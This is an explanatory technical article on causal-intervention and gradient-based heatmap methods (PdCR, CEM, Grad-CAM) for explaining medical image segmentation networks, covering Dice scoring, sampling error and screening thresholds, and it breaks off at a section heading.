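# Causal intervention as an explanation method for image segmentation models

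## Segmentation networks, target areas and interventions

Image segmentation assigns a class to every pixel of an image, so that the labels outline the things in it, such as a tumour in healthy tissue or a road beside a pavement. Neural networks now do much of this work in medicine, where clinicians use the outlines for tasks such as planning radiotherapy. A trained network is a very large set of numerical weights, and nobody can tell by reading them why the network produced a particular outline.

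Causal intervention is one way to find out which parts of an image affect a network's output. An experimenter changes the content of one region, leaves the rest alone, runs the network again and measures how the output changes. Repeating this for many regions yields a saliency map, a heatmap that ranks the parts of the image by their importance to the output. Other methods, such as Grad-CAM, produce similar-looking heatmaps differently. Grad-CAM computes its map from gradients inside the network, without changing the image.

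"How the output moves" hides a difficulty, though, because the output of a segmentation network is itself an image.

### From scores to a mask

For each pixel, the network computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns a pixel's logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. If a pixel has a logit of 2.0 for "lesion" and 0.5 for "background", the exponentials are about 7.39 and 1.65, so the probability of lesion is 7.39 / 9.04, or 0.82. Each pixel is then assigned the class with the highest probability, and the pixels assigned "lesion" make up the lesion mask. The mask does not keep the probabilities, so with two classes, a pixel with a lesion probability of 0.51 looks the same in it as one with 0.99. Three-dimensional scans work the same way, with voxels in place of pixels.

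An image classifier produces one score per class for the whole picture, so asking why it answered *cat* fairly clearly means asking which regions raise the cat score. A segmentation network labels every pixel, so an image of 256 by 256 pixels involves 65,536 decisions, which need not share an explanation. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging* (Bhati, Nahata and colleagues, 2026), a review of heatmap methods for medical scans, lists this dense output among the reasons methods built for classifiers transfer poorly to segmentation. The same patch of skin may help the network find the left edge of a lesion but mislead it at the right edge. Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Causal Reasoning Method for Explaining Medical Image Segmentation Models*, say of their own results that a patch that harms the prediction in one place may support it in another.

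Anyone seeking an explanation must first choose a target area, the part of the output to be explained, and a target score, a single number that summarises the output in that area.

Methods differ in how they choose the target area. Jiang and colleagues' PdCR, which replaces small patches one at a time, uses a square of 32 by 32 pixels. In the method's public code, *PdCR* (lcmmai), the user enters the coordinates of the square's top-left corner. In *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (Brioso, Sichili and colleagues, 2026), an expert selects part of the predicted mask, such as one connected blob or a subregion of clinical interest. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (Sakib, Aranya and colleagues, 2026), which works with everyday photographs, uses all the pixels labelled with the most frequent object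 class in the human annotation. Explaining these different areas answers different questions about a network, so there is no reason to expect the same heatmap from them.

### Dice and mean class probability

Dice measures the overlap of two masks. For a predicted mask *P* and a reference mask *Y*, with vertical bars for the number of pixels,

$$D(P,Y)=\frac{2\,|P\cap Y|}{|P|+|Y|}.$$

If the network marks 40 pixels, the reference mask has 50, and 36 pixels belong to both, Dice is 2 × 36 / (40 + 50) = 0.80. Dice is 1 for identical masks and 0 for masks that don't overlap. Dice for a target area counts only the pixels inside that area.

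The formula breaks down when both masks are empty, and authors patch it in different ways. *Exact Dice Degradation Envelopes for Label-Free Segmentation Update Selection* (2026) adds a small constant to both the numerator and the denominator, which makes the value 1 for two empty masks. Brioso and colleagues add theirs to the denominator only, which makes it 0. This sounds like bookkeeping, but in a small target area it can matter a good deal. Imagine a square over healthy skin where the network wrongly marks ten pixels and the annotation has none. An intervention that clears those ten pixels lifts Dice from roughly 0 to 1 under one convention and leaves it at 0 under the other. (Brioso and colleagues avoid the trap, since they cut their target areas out of a mask that is not empty there.)

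Mean class probability skips the mask-making step. Sakib and colleagues average the softmax probability of the target class *c* over the pixels of a mask *M*:

$$s_c(x,M)=\frac{\sum_u M_u\,p_c(x)_u}{\sum_u M_u},$$

where *x* is the image, *u* runs over its pixels, and *M* is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside. (They too add a tiny constant below the line.) Four pixels with lesion probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 give 2.6 / 4 = 0.65.

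Now suppose an intervention lowers those four values to 0.7, 0.6, 0.55 and 0.15. The mean falls to 0.50. With two classes, the same three pixels stay above one half, so neither the mask nor Dice changes. Mean class probability can therefore reveal a loss of confidence that doesn't affect Dice until a pixel changes class. But it only counts pixels inside *M*, so a spurious second lesion elsewhere in the image doesn't lower it, whereas Dice over the whole image would fall. Neither score is right in all cases. Brioso and colleagues compute four scores from the same network, including Dice, a "soft" variant built from logits, and a score aimed at false positives, to find out how much the choice of score alters the explanation.

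### Correctness or prediction

Dice needs a reference mask. The two obvious candidates are the annotation, which is the outline a human expert drew, and the mask the network produced on the unaltered image.

When Dice is computed against the annotation, a rise means that the output has become more correct, so the resulting map explains why the network did well or badly in the target area. Dice computed against the network's own mask measures only how much of the original prediction survives, right or wrong, so the map explains the prediction. Hasany, Mériaudeau and Petitjean (2024), in *MiSuRe is all you need to explain your image segmentation*, and Brioso and colleagues score altered images against the network's own mask, which has the practical advantage of needing no annotation.

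Measuring Dice against the network's original mask *P*₀ also means that no patch can come out as misleading, that is, as a patch whose replacement raises the score. The unaltered image produces *P*₀ itself, so its Dice is 2|*P*₀| / 2|*P*₀| = 1. This is the highest possible score, because the overlap of two masks is never larger than the smaller mask, and so never larger than their average size. Every intervention therefore either leaves the score at 1 or lowers it.

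In the earlier example, the predicted mask has 40 pixels, the annotated lesion has 50, and they share 36. An intervention keeps the 40 predicted pixels and adds six more, all inside the annotated lesion. The new mask has 46 pixels, of which 42 are correct.

| | Dice against the annotation | Dice against the network's own original mask |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Altered image | 0.875 | 0.93 |
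| Change | +0.075 | −0.07 |

The annotation column shows that the replaced patch had been misleading the network. The same patch looks mildly supportive in the other column because removing it changed the original prediction. Both results are correct, since one column measures agreement with the annotation and the other measures agreement with the original prediction.

The same change to a mask can lower or raise its Dice score, depending on the reference. *Exact Dice Degradation Envelopes for Label-Free Segmentation Update Selection* addresses a related problem, whether to accept a new mask in place of an old one when no annotation exists, and computes the largest Dice loss that any possible reference could produce. For the two masks above, ignoring the small constant, this loss is about 0.07 and occurs when the old mask is itself the truth. The same calculation in the other direction gives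 a largest possible gain of about 0.23, which occurs when the true lesion consists of only the six new pixels.

PdCR's published formula for the effect uses Dice without naming the reference mask. The reference must be the annotation, because Jiang and colleagues report patches that raise Dice as well as patches that lower it for all twelve networks they examine, and Dice against the network's own mask could not rise.

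Dice and similar scores reach their maximum when two masks coincide, so if the reference is the network's own original mask, an intervention cannot raise them. Mean class probability over that mask can rise, say from 0.65 to 0.70, when an intervention makes the network more confident in its original prediction. This score can therefore show effects of both signs without annotations, although a rise does not show that the prediction has become more accurate. Sakib and colleagues take *M* from the annotation, so their score is the average probability of the correct class over the real object, but it does not penalise a mask that extends beyond the object's edge.

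### The effect of an intervention

Statisticians have a standard vocabulary for questions of the form "what would have happened if". *Interpreting Low-level Vision Models with Causal Effect Maps* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2024) applies it to networks that sharpen and clean images, and illustrates it with shop sales. T-shirts and ice cream both sell better in summer, so their sales are correlated. If someone held T-shirt sales at the same level all year, ice cream would still sell better in summer, because T-shirt sales don't cause ice cream sales. The notation for this kind of intervention is the do-operator, where do(*p* = *x*) sets the variable *p* to the value *x* and leaves the rest of the system as it was.

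The remaining terms come from drug trials. Each patient has two potential outcomes, *R*₁ with the drug and *R*₀ without it, and the individual effect is *R*₁ − *R*₀. If Anna's pain would be 3 with the tablet and 7 without, the effect on her is −4. Nobody can observe this effect, because Anna either takes the tablet or doesn't. A trial can estimate the average effect over many patients by giving the drug to some and withholding it from others.

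For segmentation, Jiang and colleagues set up a chain: the image *X* goes into the network *f*, the network produces an output, and a metric *M* turns the output into a score for the target area. (This *M* is the scoring rule, no longer the mask of the earlier formula.) The intervention acts at the start of the chain and the measurement takes place at the end. Replacing patch *p* with a fill *b*, some other piece of image content, has the individual effect

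$$M\big(f(X \mid do(X_p=b))\big)-M\big(f(X)\big),$$

and the average effect is the mean of this difference over *N* fills *b*₁, …, *b*_N. Suppose the original Dice is 0.80 and four fills give 0.74, 0.78, 0.70 and 0.82. The individual effects are −0.06, −0.02, −0.10 and +0.02, and their average is −0.04. On average the prediction gets worse without the original content, so the patch is supportive, even though one of the four fills happened to improve the score.

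Two conventions can confuse readers who compare papers. Hu and colleagues subtract in the opposite order from Jiang and colleagues, original minus altered, so their supportive patches have positive effects rather than negative ones. Both groups also assign the value +∞ to patches inside the target area without measuring an effect there, because replacing that content would destroy what the network is supposed to outline or restore and make comparison with the original annotation meaningless.

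The population is also different, because a drug trial averages over people, while the average effect of a patch is taken over fills for one patch in one image. This average measures how the original content affects the prediction compared with typical replacement content, but it does not by itself establish the effect in other images.

### Why the experimenter need not correct for confounding

Much of the work in causal inference involves dealing with confounders, common causes that make two things vary together. Suppose one clinic treats mostly large lesions and its camera leaves a dark rim on every photograph. Across a collection from several clinics, dark rims will be associated with large predicted masks, even if the network doesn't use the rim. The difference in mask size between photographs with and without a rim would therefore not be evidence that the rim affects the prediction.

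*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a simple example. An algorithm takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs the first, so *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *x*₁. In the data the two inputs are always equal, and each value occurs half the time, so the average output is 1/2. Among the cases where the second input is 1, the average output is 1, so the second input appears to add 1/2, although the algorithm ignores it. If the second input is instead set to 1 in every case and the first is left unchanged, the average output stays at 1/2, so the measured effect is correctly zero.

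Setting the input works where observing it fails because setting it removes the influence of whatever normally determines it. *cc-Shapley* (2026) gives the general result that intervening on variables in a causal diagram deletes every arrow pointing into them, so no "back-door" path through a common cause remains. When an experimenter pastes a patch into an image, the experimenter determines the new content, rather than the clinic, the camera or the patient, and all the other pixels stay the same.

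Being able to rerun the network helps just as much. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) defines a counterfactual output as the one that a different setting would have produced for the same observed case, with all other external factors held fixed. We can't observe that output for Anna, but we can observe both potential outcomes for a network by running it once more on the same image. The run must be repeatable, though. In *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) restrict their causal analysis to predictors in which a given input fixes the output, excluding models that draw random parameters at each run. Brioso and colleagues kept their evaluations deterministic by switching off test-time augmentation, which runs transformed copies of an image and merges the results.

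Jiang and colleagues justify using the average effect partly by saying that confounding may bias an individual estimate. This concern is fair in a drug study but seems misplaced for a patch in a fixed image, where nothing is left to confound the comparison. Averaging does remove the dependence on one particular fill, and the four unequal numbers in the example above show why that is useful. The fill can still cause problems even without confounding. In the two-input example, forcing the second input to 1 sometimes creates the pair (0, 1), which never occurs in the data, and a pasted patch can likewise produce an image unlike those the network was trained on. The measured effect is then still a true effect on the output, but it may not reveal much about the network's ordinary behaviour.

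### Causes in the model and causes in the world

Everything so far concerns what happens between the input and the output of a computer program. Janzing and colleagues state this explicitly, though they admit it sounds trivial. They treat an algorithm's inputs as causes of its output, and distinguish these inputs from the features of the real object that the inputs record. In the world, the thing being predicted may well cause those features, rather than the other way around.

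In medical images, pixels are often effects of a disease rather than its causes, as when a melanoma produces dark, irregular pixels in a photograph. Suppose a dermatologist laid a ruler next to the lesion, and replacing the ruler's patch makes the predicted outline shrink. This is good evidence that the ruler's pixels are a cause of the network's output for this image, but no evidence that rulers have anything to do with skin cancer. Nobody would infer a link to cancer from the ruler, but the inference is much more tempting when the patch shows a faint reddening of the skin a few centimetres from the lesion. A heatmap that marks the reddening as supportive could easily be mistaken for a medical finding.

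The intervention still acts only on pixels when the network's output is scored against the annotation. The annotation provides a standard from outside the network, so a supportive patch is one that helps the network match what the expert drew.

Bhati and colleagues warn that an anatomical mask may mark a clinically relevant region without establishing that the model relied on it. Testing that reliance requires changing the region and rerunning the network.

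Some real-world causes do not correspond to any single image patch. *Decomposition of Global Feature Importance into Direct and Associative Components (DEDACT)* (2021) distinguishes a real-world variable from the model input that records it, and notes that a concept with no direct effect on the prediction may still influence it through downstream variables. A patient's age is a plausible example for skin images. The network never receives age as a number, but age changes skin texture throughout the photograph, and the texture may alter the mask. Replacing one patch tests only the texture of that patch. Measuring the effect of age itself would require comparing photographs of different people, which reintroduces confounders.

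## The case for replacing one patch at a time and averaging the effect

Perturbation-driven Causal Reasoning (PdCR), which Jiang and colleagues published in February 2026, applies these definitions to medical images. The method replaces one small patch of an image at a time, tries many replacements for it, and records the average change in Dice in a target area. Most of the procedure comes from the Causal Effect Map (CEM), which Hu and colleagues developed for image restoration, the task of turning a small, noisy or rain-streaked photograph into a clean one. CEM appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* in 2025, a year after its first version. The two methods use the same patch size, the same way of screening out irrelevant patches and some of the same settings, so CEM's more detailed tests of computing requirements and accuracy also help in judging PdCR.

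### Association, influence and sign

Hu and colleagues compare CEM with an earlier heatmap method, the Local Attribution Map (LAM), on super-resolution networks, which enlarge small images. LAM accumulates gradients to mark the input pixels linked to a chosen area of the output. They object that LAM's marks look the same whether a pixel improved or worsened the output, and they call the link a correlation. When they intervene on three patches that LAM had marked for a network named RNAN, they find that the patches do not all affect the output in the same way.

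Jiang and colleagues apply this argument to segmentation. They object that neither of the two rival heatmaps they tested can distinguish pixels that improve a prediction from pixels that harm it, and that one of them detects influences only from the area around the target. By replacing patches one at a time, an experimenter can measure even the effect of one corner of the image on a target area in the opposite corner. The procedure also needs no access to the network's internals, so it works the same way for any architecture.

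"Correlation" is a loose word for what LAM measures. A gradient measures how the output would respond to a very small change in a pixel, which is more like a small intervention than like the link between T-shirt sales and ice cream sales. Hu and colleagues also point out that CEM and LAM produce maps of very similar shape, which they count as evidence for CEM. The two methods therefore largely agree on where the influential regions are. CEM adds the sign of the effect, because its score compares the output with the correct image and can therefore show that an intervention improved the output.

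The sign of a patch's effect can identify patches that mislead the network, and Hu and colleagues tested whether altering such a patch improves the output. They measured quality by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), where a gain of 3 dB means that the mean squared error has halved. In one image, the most misleading patch lowered the PSNR of a network called RCAN by 3.43 dB in the target area. They picked a single pixel in this patch and used an optimiser to adjust its colour over 2,000 steps to bring the output closer to the correct image. PSNR rose by 5.13 dB, which cuts the mean squared error to less than a third, and the wrong texture in the output disappeared. No patch of the same image lowered the PSNR of a second network, SwinIR, by more than 0.31 dB, and optimising one pixel helped SwinIR much less.

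Hu and colleagues trace RCAN's weakness to its global pooling layers, which reduce each feature map (a grid of intermediate values) to a single number. When they replaced these layers with pooling over small neighbourhoods, the worst misleading effect shrank considerably. This is a good use of a causal effect map, because it suggested a fault that a change to the network then reduced. The pixel experiment is weaker evidence for the map. It compares two networks, whereas the natural control would be to optimise a pixel in one of RCAN's harmless patches. If that also raised PSNR by several decibels, the experiment would have shown that RCAN is fragile in general, not that CEM had found the right patch.

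### The algorithm

Without the screening step, PdCR works as follows.

1. Choose a target area of 32 by 32 pixels.
2. Run the network on the unaltered image and compute Dice in the target area.
3. Cut the image into patches of 8 by 8 pixels.
4. Replace one patch outside the target area with a crop from another image of the same dataset, run the network again, and subtract the original Dice from the new one.
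5. Do this with 50 different crops and average the 50 differences.
6. Put the original patch back and move on to the next one.
7. Give every patch inside the target area the value infinity.

The target area is small for a reason Hu and colleagues give for image restoration. The output image corresponds to the whole input image, so explaining all of the output at once would only show that all of the input matters. Both methods fill the patch with real image content because this changes what the patch shows while keeping the image close to those the network was trained on.

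A patch of 8 by 8 pixels is a compromise. Larger patches need fewer runs but disturb the image more, while smaller ones may change too little to affect the output. A 256 by 256 pixel image has 1,024 patches at this size, compared with 4,096 at 4 by 4 and 64 at 32 by 32. Hu and colleagues compared maps at several patch sizes and found that they had similar general shapes.

According to the README of the public code, hosted by the GitHub account lcmmai, one script picks test images at random and cuts up the remaining images to make fills, so no test image is filled with pieces of itself. The repository also includes 1,000 ready-made fills for demonstrations, drawn from work on two datasets, HAM10000 (photographs of skin lesions) and FIVES (photographs of the retina). In the single-image example, the top-left corner of the square target area is at (72, 88). Both numbers are multiples of 8, so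 the square covers exactly 16 patches and leaves 1,008 to test. A square not aligned with the grid would touch 20 or 25 patches.

Jiang and colleagues are inconsistent about how many patches they replace in a single run. Their introduction mentions concurrent perturbations, which suggests that several patches change together, but their method section describes replacing one patch at a time. The README does not resolve this. Only one-at-a-time replacement fits the published formula, which has no step for dividing a change in Dice among several patches replaced together. "Concurrent" may refer to speed, since a graphics card can process many altered copies of an image at once, each with a different patch replaced.

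### Two formulas with opposite signs

In the notation used earlier, PdCR's average effect of a patch *p* over *N* fills is

$$\mathrm{ATE}(p)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}M\big(f(X\mid do(X_p=b_i))\big)-M\big(f(X)\big).$$

CEM's version, for an image *I*, a network *F*, a target area *R* and *T* fills *x*₁, …, *x*_T, is

$$\phi_F[p]=M_R\big(F(I)\big)-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}M_R\big(F(I\mid do(p=x_t))\big).$$

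Apart from the symbols, the only difference is the order of subtraction, so an effect of −0.04 in PdCR corresponds to +0.04 in CEM.

PdCR reverses the sign of CEM's scale but still assigns +∞ to the patches inside the target area. That value suits CEM, because the content of those patches contributes most directly to the output there, but it falls at the misleading end of PdCR's scale. This does no harm as long as the software treats infinity as a label and draws the target area in a separate colour, but anyone who sorts the patches by effect must first remove those 16 values.

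Hu and colleagues interpret the average over fills as an "absence state", in which the patch has no particular merit or fault. With different fills, the same formula can measure something else. *CWNet* (2025), a paper on brightening dark photographs, uses the formula with PSNR as the score, but its interventions darken a region, distort its colours or add noise, at several intensities. It therefore averages over strengths of damage, and the resulting map shows how sensitive each region is to damage. These interventions would not be valid under Hu and colleagues' definition, because an intervention in CEM may change the content of a patch but must preserve the type of degradation in the image.

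### Sampling error and the number of fills

In the earlier example, four fills had individual effects of −0.06, −0.02, −0.10 and +0.02, for an average effect of −0.04. Another four fills would have produced a different average. The standard error estimates how much the average varies from one set of fills to the next:

$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{s}{\sqrt{N}},$$

where *s* is the standard deviation of the individual effects. The four effects differ from their mean by −0.02, +0.02, −0.06 and +0.06. The squares of these differences add up to 0.008. Dividing by 3, which is *N* − 1, and taking the square root gives *s* ≈ 0.052, so the standard error is 0.052 / 2, or about 0.026.

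With four fills, a 95% confidence interval for the average effect runs from about −0.12 to +0.04. The patch looks supportive, but four fills are too few to rule out that it is misleading. With 50 fills and the same spread, the standard error drops to about 0.007 and the interval narrows to roughly −0.055 to −0.025, which is enough to establish that the effect is negative. With 500 fills, the standard error would drop to about 0.002.

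Hu and colleagues used 500 fills per patch for their full maps, after plotting how the average effects of three patches stabilised as the number of fills grew. Jiang and colleagues use 50, so by the formula above, their standard errors are about three times as large as they would be with 500. This hardly matters for a patch with a strong effect, but it does matter for the many patches whose effects are close to zero. The number of patches in a map also matters. If none of the 1,008 patches had any average effect, about 50 would still have a 95% interval that excluded zero. A cluster of neighbouring patches with the same sign is therefore stronger evidence than a lone coloured square far from the target area.

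Averaging over more fills doesn't help when a patch's effects cancel out. Suppose half of all fills raise Dice by 0.05 and the other half lower it by 0.05. The average effect is zero, the same as for a patch that the network ignores, yet the prediction depends on what the patch contains. The standard deviation distinguishes the two cases, since it is about 0.05 for the first patch and zero for the second. Computing it requires no extra runs, and a second map showing each patch's standard deviation would be useful alongside the map of averages.

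### Counting the runs

For one target area in an image of 256 by 256 pixels, PdCR without screening needs 1,008 × 50 = 50,400 runs of the network, plus one for the unaltered image. Many of these runs are wasted on patches that don't influence the target area. Both methods therefore begin with three trial fills per patch. In CEM, if none of the three changes the score by at least a set threshold, the patch counts as unrelated and keeps the average of its three trial effects. The other patches get 50 fills in a second stage. Jiang and colleagues also use three trial fills, with a threshold of 0.02.

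The trials cost 1,008 × 3 = 3,024 runs, and each patch that passes costs another 50. The saving depends on how many patches pass:

| Share of patches that pass | Runs with screening | Share of the 50,400 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 5,500 | 11% |
| 30% | about 18,100 | 36% |
| 70% | about 38,300 | 76% |

These shares cover roughly the range of influential patches that Jiang and colleagues report for different networks. Screening therefore saves the most when a network relies on a few nearby patches, and little when it uses most of the image.

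Explaining several target areas in one image can save even more computation, because each run produces a mask for the whole image, and Dice can be computed from this mask in any number of squares. An image of 256 by 256 pixels divides into 64 target areas. Replacing each of the 1,024 patches 50 times takes 51,200 runs, which give the effects for all 64 areas with almost the same computation as a single area without screening. However, the user would have to evaluate the three trials for every area, since a patch may be irrelevant to one and important to another.

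A full CEM map takes 512,000 runs, with 500 fills for each of 1,024 patches. Hu and colleagues report that this took more than an hour on one NVIDIA A6000 graphics card even for a very small network, and about ten hours for a large one called HAT. Their two-stage version used 4.9% of the runs on average, or about 25,000 per map, over 280 maps from super-resolution networks. At that rate, a HAT map would take about half an hour.

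Most of this saving comes from using fewer fills, not from screening. Cutting the fills from 500 to 50 for every patch reduces the computation to 10% of the original, and screening then roughly halves the remainder. PdCR starts from 50 fills, so it gets only the saving from screening.

### How close the fast map comes to the full one

The fast maps had an average similarity of 82.6% to the full ones. Hu and colleagues compute similarity by adding up the absolute differences between the two maps, dividing by the sum of the absolute effects in the full map, and subtracting the result from 100%. Suppose a full map has three patches with effects of 5, −2 and 1, and the fast map has 4.5, −2.3 and 1.2. The differences add up to 1.0 and the absolute effects in the full map add up to 8, so the similarity is 87.5%. Large effects dominate this measure. If a fourth patch had an effect of 0.05 in the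 full map and −0.05 in the fast one, the similarity would fall by only about one percentage point, even though the patch would have changed from supportive to misleading. An average of 82.6% is therefore good evidence that the fast maps preserve the strong effects, but little evidence about the signs of the weak ones.

Hu and colleagues also tried other combinations of trial fills and second-stage fills:

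| Trial fills | Second-stage fills | Share of the full number of runs | Similarity to the full map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 1.3% | 65.3% |
| 3 | 30 | 2.8% | 78.7% |
| 1 | 50 | 2.9% | 75.9% |
| 3 | 50 | 4.9% | 82.6% |

The fast maps' gap to a perfect match with the full maps shrinks from 34.7% with 10 fills to 21.3% with 30 and 17.4% with 50. If the gap were pure sampling error, it would shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of fills, from 34.7% to 20.0% and then 15.5%. The measured figures are close to these, so most of the gap seems to be random variation from the choice of fills. A smaller part may come from screening mistakes and error in the full maps. If the gap keeps shrinking at this rate, halving what remains would take about 200 fills per patch.

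The choice of fills matters even when the number of runs is fixed. In the fast version, Hu and colleagues draw smooth crops more often than detailed ones, because smooth areas are more common in natural photographs. When they drew fills uniformly with the same number of runs, the similarity fell to 77.7%. The average depends on the distribution the fills are drawn from, so changing that distribution changes the quantity being estimated as well as its error.

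### What the threshold of 0.02 means

PdCR's threshold of 0.02 can't be interpreted without knowing the scale of Dice. If Dice runs from 0 to 1, a patch must change it by two percentage points in at least one trial to pass, whereas on a scale of 0 to 100, a change of 0.02 of a point is enough. The README of lcmmai's repository doesn't specify the scale or the reference mask. The reference must be the annotation, because the effects are both positive and negative, and the published results give a good indication of the scale.

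The threshold of 0.02 is probably in points out of 100, which makes it 0.0002 on a scale from 0 to 1, although only the source code could confirm this. For each network, Jiang and colleagues report the lowest and highest effects, averaged over images, and one of these averages is −9.28. A score between 0 and 1 can't change by more than 1, so these averages must be in points out of 100. Jiang and colleagues also say that most of the noticeable effects on skin lesions are between 0.02 and 0.2 on either side of zero. On a scale from 0 to 1, a typical influential patch would then change Dice by 2 to 20 points, which would match or exceed the strongest average effects for the same dataset, which are only about 2 to 6 points.

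This threshold is smaller than the effect of a single pixel. Suppose the network marks 500 pixels in the target area, the annotation also has 500, and 400 belong to both, so Dice is 0.80. If an intervention makes the network miss one of the correct pixels, Dice falls to 2 × 399 / 999, or about 0.7988, a loss of 0.12 points, which is six times the threshold. An extra wrong pixel lowers Dice by about 0.08 points. If PdCR computes Dice from whole pixels, as the usual formula does, screening in this example excludes only patches for which none of the three trials changes Dice by even one pixel's worth.

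A low threshold excludes few influential patches for having too small an effect. But it can also make irrelevant patches look influential in the final map, if 0.02 is also the boundary between the two there, as the reported range of 0.02 to 0.2 suggests. For example, a patch might have no average effect, while its individual fills shift the prediction by a pixel or two in either direction, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. With 50 fills, the standard error is 0.2 / √50, or about 0.028 points, which is larger than the boundary. The measured average would then fall outside the range from −0.02 to +0.02 in about 48% of cases, half of them positive and half negative.

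Random error alone could thus scatter equal numbers of supportive and misleading patches across the map. Jiang and colleagues report nearly equal numbers for skin lesions, and random error may explain some of that balance. Average effects of several points are far too large to be explained this way. A simple check is to compute the same map twice with new fills and count how many patches keep their sign.

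### Patches that the trials miss

Three trials are enough to detect a patch that reacts to almost any change, but some patches react only to certain fills. A stretch of plain skin might have no influence when replaced by other plain skin, and a strong one when replaced by a dark hair or the edge of a lesion. If a patch reacts to one fill in five, each trial has a 4/5 chance of missing it, and all three miss it with probability

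$$\left(\tfrac{4}{5}\right)^3=0.512.$$

The screening therefore has about a 50% chance of discarding a patch that reacts to one fill in five. The chance is 73% for a patch that reacts to one fill in ten and 12.5% for one that reacts to half of the fills. Getting it below 5% for the one-in-five patch would take 14 trials, more than a quarter of the 50 fills that screening is supposed to save.

The missed patches may still be important. If one fill in five lowers Dice by 5 points and the others have no effect, the average effect is −1 point, which is 50 times the threshold on the scale from 0 to 100. Whether the final map shows this patch as clearly supportive or as irrelevant would depend on chance.

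Hu and colleagues' figures suggest that patches of this kind are fairly common in super-resolution. The share of runs in each row of their table depends on how many patches pass the screening, so the pass rate can be calculated from it. The rate is about 27% with one trial fill and between 35% and 43% with three, depending on the row. A single trial would therefore have missed at least a fifth of the patches that three trials find, and a fourth or fifth trial would presumably find more. No equivalent figures exist for PdCR, but its image content is at least as varied, with hairs, rulers and lesion edges among the possible fills for a patch of skin.

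One remedy would be to choose the trial fills deliberately instead of at random, for example one dark, one bright and one with a sharp edge. This would test each patch with three very different changes without extra computation. The second stage could still draw its fills at random, so the average effects of the patches that pass would remain comparable.

### Many fills, one image

An average effect covers many fills but only one image, so it may be very precise but applies only to that image. It is like a hypothetical trial that compares one patient's response to a drug with the same patient's responses to 50 different placebos.

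Increasing the number of fills from 50 to 500 makes the estimate for this image more accurate but adds no information about other images. An experimenter can't simply average the effect of patch number 300 over many photographs, because the same position may show plain skin in one and a ruler in another. Comparing images requires a summary that means the same thing in each, such as the share of misleading patches or the size of the strongest effect. The uncertainty of that comparison depends mainly on the number of images.

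CEM's own results show how far a single image can differ from the average. In the image described earlier, the most misleading patch lowered performance by 3.43 dB for RCAN, 4.98 dB for SAN and at most 0.31 dB for SwinIR. Hu and colleagues conclude that RCAN is more vulnerable than SwinIR. Over their test set of 150 difficult images, however, the average losses are 0.31 dB for RCAN, 0.29 dB for SAN and 0.28 dB for SwinIR. On a typical image from this set, a misleading patch therefore reduces performance by about the same amount for all three networks, though RCAN and SAN may still be prone to severe failures that are rare enough that they would barely change the average.

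## The case for gradient maps such as Grad-CAM

A PdCR map can take more than 50,000 runs of the network, while Grad-CAM produces a heatmap from one run and one partial pass backwards through the network. The backward pass computes gradients, which measure how fast a score would change if a number inside the network rose very slightly. Training a network also requires computing gradients, so standard software does it quickly.

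### From image classes to target areas

A convolutional network turns an image into stacks of feature maps. Each map, or channel, is a grid of numbers called activations, which are high where the network detects a certain pattern, such as a dark edge. Deeper layers usually have coarser grids and respond to more complex patterns. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) expected the last convolutional layers of a classifier to offer the best compromise between meaning and spatial detail.

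1. Run the network and take the logit *y* of the class to be explained.
2. Compute the gradient of *y* with respect to every activation in the chosen layer.
3. Average the gradients over all locations in a channel, which gives one weight per channel.
4. Multiply each channel by its weight and add up the channels.
5. Set negative values to zero.
6. Enlarge the coarse grid to the size of the image.

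For channel *k* with activations *A*ᵏ on a grid of *Z* locations, steps 3 to 5 are

$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big),$$

where ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

The averaging comes from CAM, an older method for classifiers that average each feature map and then take a weighted sum of the averages. In such a network, every location in a channel has the same gradient, so averaging the gradients loses no information. The map before step 5 therefore divides the class score exactly among the locations, apart from a constant factor. *Reliable Explainability of Deep Learning Spatial-Spectral Classifiers for Improved Semantic Segmentation* (2025) calls this property conservativeness, meaning that the contributions of all locations should add up to the class score. A segmentation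 network can't end with such an average, because it has to give each pixel its own label.

Vinogradova, Dibrov and Myers (2020), in *Towards Interpretable Semantic Segmentation via Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping*, adapted the method by changing only the score. Their Seg-Grad-CAM replaces *y* with the sum of the class logits over the target area *M*:

$$y=\sum_{(i,j)\in M} y_{ij}.$$

The target area can be one pixel, one object or the whole image. They tested the method on street scenes with a U-Net. This network's encoder shrinks the image to a small grid, called the bottleneck, and its decoder enlarges it again. When they took gradients at the bottleneck, the heatmap for the class "sky" was strongest on a tree. They suggest that trees may help the network recognise sky, which is plausible, but they did not test this by altering the tree.

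Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly keeps the same method and varies its settings. *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations* (2025) averages the logits over the entire output and compares Grad-CAM with seven related methods. Three of the seven use no gradients, and two of those three set their weights by measuring how far a score such as Dice falls, which reintroduces a kind of intervention. *Soft-CAM* (2025) points out that this requires many extra forward passes.

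*A Cascaded Framework with a Cross-Attention-Guided Mamba-CNN Model* (2026) applies the original formula to 3D brain scans, in blocks of 128 voxels per side. It scales each block's map to between 0 and 1, then assembles the maps into one heatmap. This scaling can make weak evidence in one block look as bright as strong evidence in another, so brightness isn't a reliable way to compare evidence across blocks.

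The name "Grad-CAM" has become less precise. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), an audit of the literature, describes "Grad-CAM-style" methods that skip the channel averages and multiply gradients directly with an attention map, the grid of weights a transformer uses to combine parts of its input. Two papers that report Grad-CAM results may therefore have used different formulas.

### How averaging discards location

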